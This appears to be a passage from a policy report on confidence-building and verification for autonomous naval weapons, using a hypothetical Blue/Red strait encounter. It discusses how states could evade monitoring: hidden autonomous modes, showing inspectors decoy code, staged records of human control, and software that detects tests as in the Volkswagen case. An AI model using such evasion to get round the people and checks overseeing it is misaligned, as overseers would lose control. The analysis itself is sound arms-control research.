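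Ukraine used the Vienna Document's 48-hour procedure in February 2022 to ask Russia about its troops on the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The document still exists, but Russia stopped sharing its military data in 2023.

In April 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives crews a list of English phrases and a set of coloured flares, and advises commanders not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another country's ship. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes a draft that describes the code as "not legally binding". The code remains voluntary and applies to navies, although confrontations in disputed waters are often between coast guards. According to the U.S. Pacific Fleet, the captain of one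 American destroyer expected every member of the bridge watch team to be proficient in the code.

### Two boats meet at night

Suppose Blue and Red have accepted the same rules as these navies. At two in the morning, a Blue boat on patrol meets a Red boat of about the same size. Both boats are uncrewed and carry guns and missiles. Each has a supervisor ashore who is also watching several other boats.

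It is unclear whether the 1972 agreement would apply. Its definition of a warship includes being "manned by a crew", and it covers only manned aircraft. It also counts naval auxiliaries as ships, so a government might include uncrewed boats as auxiliaries. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and both Blue and Red claim the strait. The 1989 agreement is better on both points, because it covers any warship or military aircraft and was meant to apply in territorial waters as well. The collision regulations do not rule out uncrewed vessels, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

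If both governments decide to apply the rules anyway, their boats must first detect each other. Blue's radar picks up the other boat ten kilometres away. But the collision regulations require a look-out "by sight and hearing", and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* treats how a vessel without a crew can comply as an open question. Cameras and microphones could probably keep watch as well as a tired human look-out. An international code for autonomous cargo ships has applied since July 2026, but it is voluntary and does not cover warships.

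The U.S. Naval Institute explains that uncrewed boats with engines count as power-driven vessels, so the usual rules for giving way apply. If the two boats' paths cross and Red is on Blue's right, Blue must keep clear while Red holds its course. Software can work this out from the boats' positions and courses. On a crewed ship, an officer who doubted that the other vessel would turn could call its bridge, but these boats have no crew to make or answer the call.

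Blue's boat then signals that it is turning. Red's software can recognise a standard signal and acknowledge it within a second. An acknowledgement between crewed ships suggests that an officer has understood the message, but between two machines it shows only that the message arrived and matched an entry in a list. That is enough for signalling a turn, but not for a warning about something not on the list.

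Suppose a routine radar check leads to an exchange of fire between Blue and Red. At two kilometres, Blue's automatic gun turns to track the Red boat. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids this if it amounts to a simulated attack, and the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea advises against aiming fire-control radar. Both rules can be written into a vessel's software, so it can follow them without a crew. If Blue and Red had done this, the exchange of fire would probably never have started.

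Suppose Blue's programmers forgot. Red's supervisor sees the gun on a camera and calls "Blue warship" on the radio channel that ships monitor for emergencies. Blue's boat has to relay the call to shore, where its supervisor must notice it, understand it and reply. Here the rules most clearly assume that a person is in contact with the vessel. If jamming has cut the link, nobody answers, and Red cannot tell whether Blue missed the call or is ignoring it.

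The 1989 agreement also relies on a person to decide what to do. It defines a commander as the individual with authority to command or lead a ship, so a lieutenant ashore could qualify. But it requires "personnel" to communicate, investigate and stop dangerous activity, and Blue's personnel can do none of these things while the link is down. Until the link returns, the boat will fire or turn away according to rules written months earlier.

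The rules work better after the incident. Both boats have recorded everything, and the U.S. Navy considers video by far the most convincing evidence of a violation. If Red complains about the gun at the annual meeting, Blue can change all fifty boats with one software update, which is much easier than retraining fifty crews.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest, as an idea for further study, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for weapons at sea and in the air. It would contain rules for how autonomous weapons behave near other countries' forces, and could also provide for a hotline and notice of deployments in disputed areas. One of their models is prize law, the old rules about capturing ships in wartime. Captains spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so states agreed in advance which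 ships captains could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat captured crews.

Rules of this kind are much easier to verify than limits on software, because Red can see how close Blue's boat comes and where its gun points but cannot read the boat's code.

Horowitz and Scharre do not draft the rules. One rule would probably have to set a fixed distance, because the 1972 agreement's requirement that pilots use "the greatest caution and prudence" is hard to program into a small boat. The 1972 negotiators left the question of fixed distances to a committee, and none were ever added to the agreement.

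A rough figure follows from how fast two vessels approach each other and how long a person needs to react. If the closing speed is v and the supervisor needs time t, the boat should alert the supervisor at a distance of at least

d = v × t.

Two boats heading straight for each other, each at 30 knots, close at about 31 metres a second. If a supervisor needs thirty seconds to respond, the boat must raise the alarm when the other is about 930 metres away. For a helicopter flying at 150 knots towards a boat approaching at 30 knots, the distance is about 2.8 kilometres. Pilots now fly much closer than that. In June 2026, according to the Russian embassy's account in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026), a Danish military helicopter came within ten metres of a Russian warship.

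Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a rule that a state could announce by itself, under which its autonomous weapons would fire only if someone fired at them first. If every state did this, they write, the result could be stable. But Blue's boat had mistaken Red's helicopter for a missile, so the rule would have saved the helicopter only if "fired at" meant that something had hit the boat. Blue could accept this stricter rule on a quiet patrol, when it would risk one uncrewed boat, but would be much less willing to keep it if it expected a first strike that could sink forty boats.

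The table matches the other measures to the risks they would reduce.

| Measure | What Blue would do | Risk it mainly reduces | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Show a light or send a signal when a boat selects its own targets | Red misreads who decided to attack | Blue can switch the light on or off at will |
| Notifying deployments | Tell Red where and when autonomous boats will patrol | Red mistakes a patrol for an offensive | Red learns Blue's patrol routes |
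| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous boats out of part of the strait | Accidents and fast interactions | Blue may seem to give up its claim |
| Hotline | Keep an officer on call who can answer for the boats | Retaliation after an accident | Too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds |
| Shared test standards | Test against an agreed set of situations | Mistaken identity | Red's weapons may improve too |
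| Accident reports | Tell Red promptly what went wrong | Red assumes an accident was deliberate | Red learns about a weakness |

Marking is the most novel of these measures and perhaps the hardest to get right. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, the other pilot can believe the signal because the missiles are visible, but a light on a boat doesn't prove anything about the boat's software. Horowitz and Scharre add that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal, or more so. The number of signals is also a problem, since the European Defence Agency's (2022) guide to uncrewed ships lists at least five methods of control, with "autonomous" as the fifth.

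Still, Blue would have good reason to use the light honestly if it wanted to avoid accidents, because Red's pilots would probably keep away from a boat that might fire without human approval. Blue would be more tempted to cheat after an attack, when it might want to blame the software for something a person had ordered. Recordings might show who was in control, which the light alone can't do.

Notification requires less of both sides, but operators often fail to notify even friendly authorities. The US Coast Guard found several operators running uncrewed vessels near major West Coast ports without telling the local officer in charge, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*. In the strait, a notice that ten boats would patrol a certain area on Tuesday would help Red's admirals recognise a routine patrol, but not help the pilot who flew too close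 to one of the boats.

### Voluntary declarations and the US–China talks

States have so far preferred general promises to an agreement of this kind. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its most useful commitment for the strait is to build safeguards that let a military detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding. It also creates no channel for rivals to communicate, so Blue could comply fully without Red learning anything about Blue's boats.

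The declaration developed alongside a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending agreed to principles including human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China joined them, although the United States had supported the texts from the two earlier summits.

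Under the 2023 revision of Pentagon directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. These rules are sensible protections against unintended engagements, but they apply only to the US armed forces, and a later defence secretary can rewrite them without asking any other government.

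China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Academics and former officials from the two countries have met unofficially for longer, including in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. Horowitz and Scharre note that such meetings carry little risk because the participants cannot commit their governments, which also limits what the meetings can achieve. In 2020 a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, publicly recommended confidence-building measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. The two governments do not yet have a public agreement on how their autonomous weapons should behave when they encounter each other.

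### Would rivals keep such rules?

An obvious objection to these agreements is that nobody can enforce them. An official quoted by Naval Technology admitted that the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea would not stop anyone determined to make trouble. Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces have continued despite the code and two bilateral agreements.

Unintended escalation is a problem for governments that do not want a war. The 1972 agreement had no court and no penalties, but each navy knew that the other could harass its ships in return, and the annual meeting gave both a way to complain before retaliating. Horowitz and Scharre also cite India and China, which agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit military activity near their disputed Himalayan border. The agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms,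 which probably kept the death toll down.

Weak legal status may even make a code easier for governments to accept. Marine Link quotes a speaker who thought the 2014 code's lack of "legal teeth" would give China and other countries more flexibility. A government can accept a voluntary rule about flares without appearing to concede anything about who owns an island.

The stronger complaint is political: an agreement that depends on regular meetings may fail just when Blue and Red need it. According to Lawfare, American and Russian rules have worked well historically, but dangerous encounters increased as relations worsened. The 1980 meeting went ahead because officials decided to attend, and after 2021 they stopped meeting. CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war* reported in November 2026 that violent incidents there had surged. Installing the rules in the boats' software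 would partly remedy this, because they would keep working after the admirals stopped talking, unless one side uninstalled them.

Critics can also object that the rules would reveal tactics. If Blue announces that its boats raise the alarm at 930 metres, Red can hover at 950. If Blue shares its test methods, it may help Red build weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this second problem and conclude that a state must weigh the danger of a rival having reliable weapons against the danger of it having unreliable ones. Blue would like Red's boats to be good at recognising fishing vessels but bad at hitting frigates, and the two skills overlap.

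The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a more reassuring precedent for rules of behaviour. American and Soviet captains told each other when they were about to turn or launch aircraft, but did not have to reveal their orders or how their weapons worked. Blue could likewise publish a minimum distance and a ban on aiming guns while keeping its target profiles secret.

A government can use even the offer of an incident agreement to criticise another, as Russia's dispute with Denmark shows. Twelve NATO members, not including Denmark, have incident agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. In September 2026 Reuters' *Russia Accuses Danish Military Helicopters of making Dangerous Maneuvers Near Its Warships* (2026) reported that Moscow had sent Copenhagen an official complaint. In October,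 Карташов writes, the Russian embassy announced that Denmark had refused to discuss an agreement and presented this as a rejection of de-escalation. By Russia's own account, its corvette *Soobrazitelny* had fired two red signal flares towards a Danish helicopter. Raynova shows that most of Russia's agreements with NATO members forbid firing signal rockets towards the other side's aircraft, so the corvette had quite possibly just broken a rule that Russia was demanding.

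Autonomous boats would create new ways to exploit the rules. If Red knows that Blue's boats always give way to a vessel on their right, it can send a line of cheap boats from that side and push Blue's patrol out of the strait without firing a shot. A human captain would soon recognise the trick. The 1972 agreement also obliged ships to obey the collision regulations, but it gave the navies a forum to discuss such behaviour. A rule for autonomous boats would need to be corrected regularly in the same way.

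Finally, governments might adopt these measures to avoid accepting real limits. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a broad code of conduct could weaken the momentum towards more substantial cooperation. The Cold War record shows little sign of this. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed at the same summit as the first limits on nuclear arsenals, and the 1989 agreement preceded the CFE Treaty by only a year. Cold War rivals seem to have signed both kinds of agreement when relations allowed it.

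The comparison is less comforting today because talks on conventional limits in Europe have stopped and a government could present marking lights and a hotline as all that anyone can achieve. FAS notes that the 1972 agreement did not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. An incidents agreement for the strait would have the same limit. It could stop Blue's gun from following a Red boat, but each side would still have fifty boats with missiles accurate enough to make shooting first worthwhile.

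## Why treaty compliance is hard to verify in software

Red can watch whether Blue keeps to rules about distances and gun angles, but a treaty against autonomous attack would be harder to check. Suppose they agree that no uncrewed boat may fire until a person has approved the target, and Red sends inspectors to Blue's harbour. The inspectors can count the fifty boats, measure the hulls, open the launchers and photograph the antennas. Blue might even let them watch a firing trial. They could do this for a week and still not know whether the boats wait for a person's approval before firing.

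Whether the boat can fire without human approval depends on its software. The control code determines whether the launcher needs a command from shore. The model weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, determine what the boat classifies as a missile. A small settings file, loaded before each patrol, might set the patrol area and turn the automatic mode on or off. The communications software could have the boat request approval whenever it has a link and fire on its own when jamming cuts the link. An inspector on the pier, with the link working, would see a boat under human control.

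Inspectors can't verify compliance by counting boats, because the same hull can run under remote control or autonomously. If they count fifty boats, all fifty could be autonomous weapons, or none could be. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) says that converting a remotely controlled weapon could be as simple as throwing a software switch. As with its aircraft, Blue could also install the banned version after the inspectors left, and CNAS points out that a state can do this much faster than it can build missiles.

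If the treaty let inspectors read the code, Blue could show them a harmless version and run another at sea. Even if inspectors saw the real code, they might not learn everything from it. Fujimoto and Benz write that interpretability research, which tries to make a neural network's workings understandable to people, cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. This is a bigger obstacle to predicting what the boat will shoot at than to finding out whether it needs permission to shoot, since the permission rule is probably in ordinary code.

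The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Cold War inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. This method would not work for the two modes of Blue's boat because they have no such physical difference to measure.

### Why Blue won't simply open its computers

Blue could try to settle the question by giving Red's inspectors complete access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states usually refuse. In their model one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt to cheat. If τ is too low, cheating pays. But monitoring good enough to raise τ may also reveal other military secrets, and if it reveals too many, the monitoring state does better by exploiting them than by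 keeping the deal. When states can't monitor each other well enough without cooperation, a deal is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max,

where τ_min is the least monitoring that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that is safe for the inspected side.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let G be what Blue gains from cheating undetected and L what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay when τL is at least (1 − τ)G, so

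τ_min = G / (G + L).

Let E be the military advantage that Red would get from complete inspection, and assume that partial inspection gives it a proportionate share. If the treaty is worth V to Red, Red will keep it as long as τE is no more than V, so

τ_max = V / E.

| | Tanks | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's gain from undetected cheating (G) | 10 | 60 |
| Blue's loss if caught (L) | 40 | 40 |
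| Red's advantage from complete inspection (E) | 20 | 60 |
| Value of the treaty to Red (V) | 15 | 15 |
| Least monitoring that deters cheating | 20% | 60% |
| Most monitoring that is safe for Blue | 75% | 25% |

A treaty on tanks would work with any level of monitoring between 20 and 75 percent. Red needs at least 60 percent monitoring for a treaty on the software, but Blue can safely allow only 25 percent, so no level would work for both.

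The figures are invented, but the columns differ for these reasons. A few dozen hidden tanks would not change a war much, and hiding hundreds would take years, but a software update could change all fifty boats overnight. Red mostly learns where Blue keeps its tanks when it inspects them, but it could learn how to fool Blue's targeting software by reading it.

The earlier missile battle between two fleets of fifty boats illustrates how much that could matter. Suppose Red learns from the code how to disguise its boats, so that Blue's missiles hit only 10 percent of the time while Red's still hit 80 percent. Blue would then lose even if it fired first, because it would sink only five boats and Red's remaining 45 would sink 36 of Blue's.

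A heavier penalty for cheating could make a software treaty possible. With the other figures unchanged, Blue's loss if caught would have to reach 180, more than four times the figure in the table. But Red would have to make such a threat believable, and punishing Blue that severely might itself start the war.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring exposed cheating and revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Many of the technical proposals below try to get closer to this kind of monitoring.

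Their historical cases suggest the trade-off is real. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which it thought the United States would use to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the programmes had ended. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could watch battleships being built, so no country had to admit inspectors.

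*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to study an agreement between two rivals to pause the development of advanced AI. The agreement can last only while effective monitoring costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In Gan's illustrative calculation, it can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the military secrets it reveals, and for Blue's boats the loss of those secrets would probably matter more.

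### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. The harder this is, the more closely inspectors need to look. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. With wider use, an inspector can learn more about things the treaty does not cover.

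Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. Armies use armoured vehicles widely, but these are easy to tell from civilian vehicles, so limited inspections were enough for the CFE Treaty. Technologies that are both widely integrated and hard to distinguish from civilian versions fall into what they call a "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to end up there too. Persi Paoli and colleagues found in 2020 that two decades of attempts to apply traditional arms control to digital technologies had struggled.

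The comparison between military and civilian uses does not quite fit Blue's boats, which carry missiles and are obviously military. Red has to tell a permitted weapon from a banned one when both are military and share every visible part, which is arguably harder. Integration applies more directly, because the code that recognises missiles for Blue's boats may also run on its frigates. An inspector who studied the boats would then learn about the frigates as well.

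A technology can also enter or leave the dead zone. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because the Soviets launched missiles and space rockets from similar sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. This made arms control easier because American analysts could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

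Politics also matters. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. A new government in Blue might accept inspections that the old one had refused, even if Blue's boats were the same.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. Altmann updates this proposal in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

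If an operator ashore ordered one of Blue's boats to fire at 02:14:07, the console would save what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. It would then compute a hash of the whole record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

A "glass box", a recorder whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the order. It sends both to a second glass box on the boat, which separately records that a missile left at 02:14:08. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, but Blue keeps the records. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks Blue for the records. It recomputes the hashes from those records and compares them with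 the ones it collected.

If the hashes match, Blue has shown that nobody edited the record after the organisation received the hash. The times and the code in the second box also indicate that an order came from a console in contact with the boat before the missile was fired. Red learns nothing about Blue's targeting code and only a little about some old attacks. This method handles the secrecy problem well, and the equipment is cheap because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

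But a hash only shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, so a record that was false from the start would also pass. Blue could let software fire the weapon and add a staged video of someone's hands pressing the button. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for people, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could direct. Blue could hide the speed by making its software wait a few seconds, but it would then lose part of the advantage of cheating.

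Random checks help only if the inspectors can recognise a false record. If five of Blue's last hundred attacks were autonomous and the organisation examines twenty at random, it has about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, but a good forgery would still pass. Blue could also use boats that it never registered, or claim that a boat sank before anyone collected its data. Even when a record is genuine, the person who gave the order may have exercised very little judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have passed this test because a person gave the order.

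Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet studied cheating systematically, and that weapons that destroy themselves when they attack need different rules. These weapons would have to send their data to the control station before impact, which jamming could prevent.

The scheme also delays access by design, because immediate access would help the enemy during a war, but Red's admirals need an answer about their helicopter that evening. Altmann suggests that states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. Blue could then hand over the record at once, and Red could check that Blue had not edited it since the hash was made. But if a treaty already banned autonomous attacks, Blue would have to choose between admitting a violation by handing over an accurate record and letting Red suspect that someone had ordered the attack.

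In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed using cryptography to declare and verify NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) recounts. An army could seal a list of its tanks' locations and open only the entries that inspectors picked. The inspectors could then visit those locations and count the tanks. But if Blue opened a sealed copy of its software, inspectors could confirm only that it was the copy Blue had sealed, not that the boats were running it.

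### Proof of the software on board

Secure hardware might fill that gap. A secure chip contains a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the boat's computer starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with the key. An inspector can compare the signed hash with that of an approved version without seeing the code, but someone both sides trust must have examined the approved version first.

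A stricter chip would block any order to fire that lacked an operator's digital signature. By enforcing a rule, it would give much stronger assurance about future behaviour than a chip that only reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting chips of this kind, designed for data centres, to drones and military systems. The paper calls the idea "still quite speculative" and leaves open whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules that a machine can check. A chip could check whether an operator signed the order, but not whether the operator understood the situation.

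At best, the chip proves which software it loaded. Blue could connect the launcher to a second, hidden computer, which could be cheap. The computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia cost only a few hundred dollars. If the hash doesn't cover the settings file, Blue could turn on the automatic mode without changing the hash. Blue's engineers would also have years to attack the chip in their own workshop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can extract information from secure chips by analysing their power use and timing, and warns against assuming that security demonstrated in data centres will carry over to devices in the field.

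Continuous monitoring would make it harder to change the software between inspections, but CNAS warns that it could also cause false alarms. If one state installed a routine improvement just before a conflict, the monitor would raise an alarm and its rival might conclude that the state was breaking the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this problem because its monitoring can miss cheating but never gives a false alarm.

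### Methods built for data centres

Most of the 2025 and 2026 research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres, where companies train and run the most powerful models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is likely feasible for many of these agreements if there is substantial political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers: features built into chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously check how declared clusters use their chips,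 and would allow an international council to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance.

These methods depend on features of data centres that a small boat does not share.

| Method | Why it can work in a data centre | Problem on Blue's boats |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips | Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips | One cheap processor may be enough |
| Network taps | The chips must exchange data with each other | The computer can select a target without sending anything |
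| Power sensors | Training uses a lot of electricity for weeks | Recognising a target takes little power and less than a second |
| Permanent inspectors | The building stays in one place | The boats are at sea with nobody on board |
| Repeating past computations | Inspectors can rerun a sample on similar chips | The boat must save its sensor data, and may sink with it |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Many employees know what the chips are doing | Fewer people may know, and military secrecy binds them |

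The limits of the newer papers also suggest that compliance is hard to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which are closer to what a small weapon would carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to collect evidence of how a declared cluster is used, but does not try to prevent the use of undeclared computers.

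Of the methods used to verify conventional treaties, whistleblowers and spies carry over best to software, since they do not depend on the hardware. An engineer who wrote the hidden automatic mode could tell Red about it, and Blue would struggle to identify which engineer had talked. But Red could not count on finding such a person.

Rerunning past computations could also help investigate an accident. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can predict a language model's output exactly, on several types of Nvidia data-centre chip, if the verifier knows the model weights, the hardware, the software versions and a few other details. If Blue's boat had saved its radar and infrared readings, an examiner could run them through the declared software and see whether it would have fired on the helicopter. If the result differed from what the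 boat did, that would suggest the boat had been running something else. But the examiner would need Blue's model weights, which are among the things Blue most wants to keep from Red, and someone would have to show that the method works on the small processors that boats carry.

### Watching tests and limiting hardware

Inspectors could cut the boat's communications link during a trial and send a target towards it. Firing would show that Blue had broken the treaty, but a boat that held its fire in the trial might still fire on its own in war. Its software could detect a trial from the boat's position, or allow it to fire on its own only after receiving a wartime code. Volkswagen used similar deception in millions of diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only until the test was over.

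Gubrud and Altmann were more hopeful about detecting Blue's tests. They argued in 2013 that effective autonomous weapons would require extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. But a satellite photograph of fifty boats on exercise does not show whether a person or software is choosing the targets, and Blue could do some of the testing in simulation. Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still feasible, partly because armed forces did not yet depend on these weapons, but warned that it might be too late within a few years. The war in Ukraine has since weakened that argument.

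A treaty could instead limit what inspectors can see. Several Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because inspectors could not easily check the warheads. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could similarly ban all small armed drones, including those with human operators.

A limit on the number of boats is the simplest kind to check. Inspectors cannot tell from a count how many of Blue's boats are autonomous, but if Blue has hidden none, the total is the most there could be. If the treaty allowed ten boats and Blue kept to that limit, Red would face at most ten firing on their own, even if Blue lied about which were autonomous. Blue could get around the limit by fitting launchers to civilian speedboats, which are cheap and easy to hide.

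Inspectors could check range fairly well too, by measuring fuel tanks and watching trials. Short-range boats could not cross the strait to attack Red's harbours, but Blue could add fuel or launch them from a larger ship. A rule might also require each boat to transmit regularly while at sea. Red could listen for the signals, and an attack by a silent boat would be suspicious. But the signals would presumably be encrypted, so Red could not tell an operator's commands from meaningless traffic.

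The drawback of all these limits is that they also restrict weapons under human control. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, since inspectors can look for guns, bomb bays and the fittings that hold missiles under a wing. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

### Treaties that work without inspectors

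Supporters of a ban can reply that states often keep agreements nobody verifies. AMC Insights (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. It regards such agreements as fragile, but Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect several of them, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. CNAS finds that formal inspections are not essential as long as states can see whether others comply.

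The ban on anti-personnel mines also has no regular inspections. Its parties report on the stocks they are destroying, and campaigners publish the Landmine Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. The five countries that recently left the treaty did so openly, and not because they had found secret stocks elsewhere.

Altmann writes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used complaints about verification to avoid arguing against arms control openly. An American commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements.

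All this is a good argument against waiting for perfect verification, but a weaker argument that a ban on autonomous attack would work like the bans on blinding lasers and mines. Doctors could examine the eyes of soldiers injured by lasers, and people can find mines in the ground, but a missile leaves the same wreckage whether a person or software chose the target.

Secret cheating would also matter more than it does with blinding lasers. A hidden store of those lasers would be unlikely to win a war, so a government can keep its promise even if it suspects its neighbour of cheating. In the strait, a hidden automatic mode could decide a battle within minutes. Gubrud and Altmann similarly think that inspections, sealed records and investigations would be enough for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but that weapons of strategic concern may need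 stronger measures.

Red might therefore accept some doubt about whether Blue's sentry guns need human permission to fire. It would be much less likely to accept the same doubt about fifty missile boats, and would probably keep its own automatic mode ready to install.

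## Why the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave escalation out

Governments would have to agree on a rule for autonomous weapons before they could argue about inspecting each other's software for compliance. They are trying to do this mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. Since 2017 these states have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, made up mostly of diplomats, along with military officers and lawyers. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its most detailed text so far, but very little of it concerns how autonomous weapons might start or widen a war.

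That text did not address escalation even before Russia and the United States cut a good deal from it. Campaigners mostly blame those two countries for its weakness, but the fuller draft of December 2025 would also have let Blue send fifty armed boats into the strait without telling Red anything about them.

### A convention about suffering

The CCW grew out of humanitarian law. According to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation*, it prohibits or restricts weapons that states believe cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, all follow from that purpose.

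In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate with the same emphasis. They asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", taking the existing protocols as an example, and left open whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped for a result before the end of 2025, but the group needed until the last evening of its last session.

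A convention with a humanitarian purpose could still include measures against escalation. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines require armies to record where they lay minefields and to share those records once the fighting ends, so the convention already contains a duty to give an enemy useful information. But that duty exists to protect people who later walk across the ground. A hotline between Blue and Red would need a different justification, and looking for one was not part of the group's mandate.

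A bigger obstacle is that there is no armed conflict in the strait yet. The Red Cross interprets the Geneva Conventions to mean that a conflict between two states can begin with the first shot, but not if that shot was fired by mistake. The law might therefore never apply to the attack on Red's helicopter unless Red shot back.

### The December draft in the strait

The group worked from a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what a humanitarian agreement on autonomous weapons might contain.

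It begins by prohibiting states from using autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also prohibits them from aiming autonomous weapons at civilians. Blue's boats would easily comply with these rules, since they carry ordinary missiles and search for military targets in open water.

The draft then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states "should" take to ensure it. Several of these would make the strait safer, though they are meant to protect civilians. One is to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.

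At one error in 10,000 encounters, Blue's 4,500 encounters gave a 36 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack. Limiting the automatic mode to two hours a day would reduce that chance to about 4 percent, because only about 375 encounters would fall within those hours if they were spread evenly.

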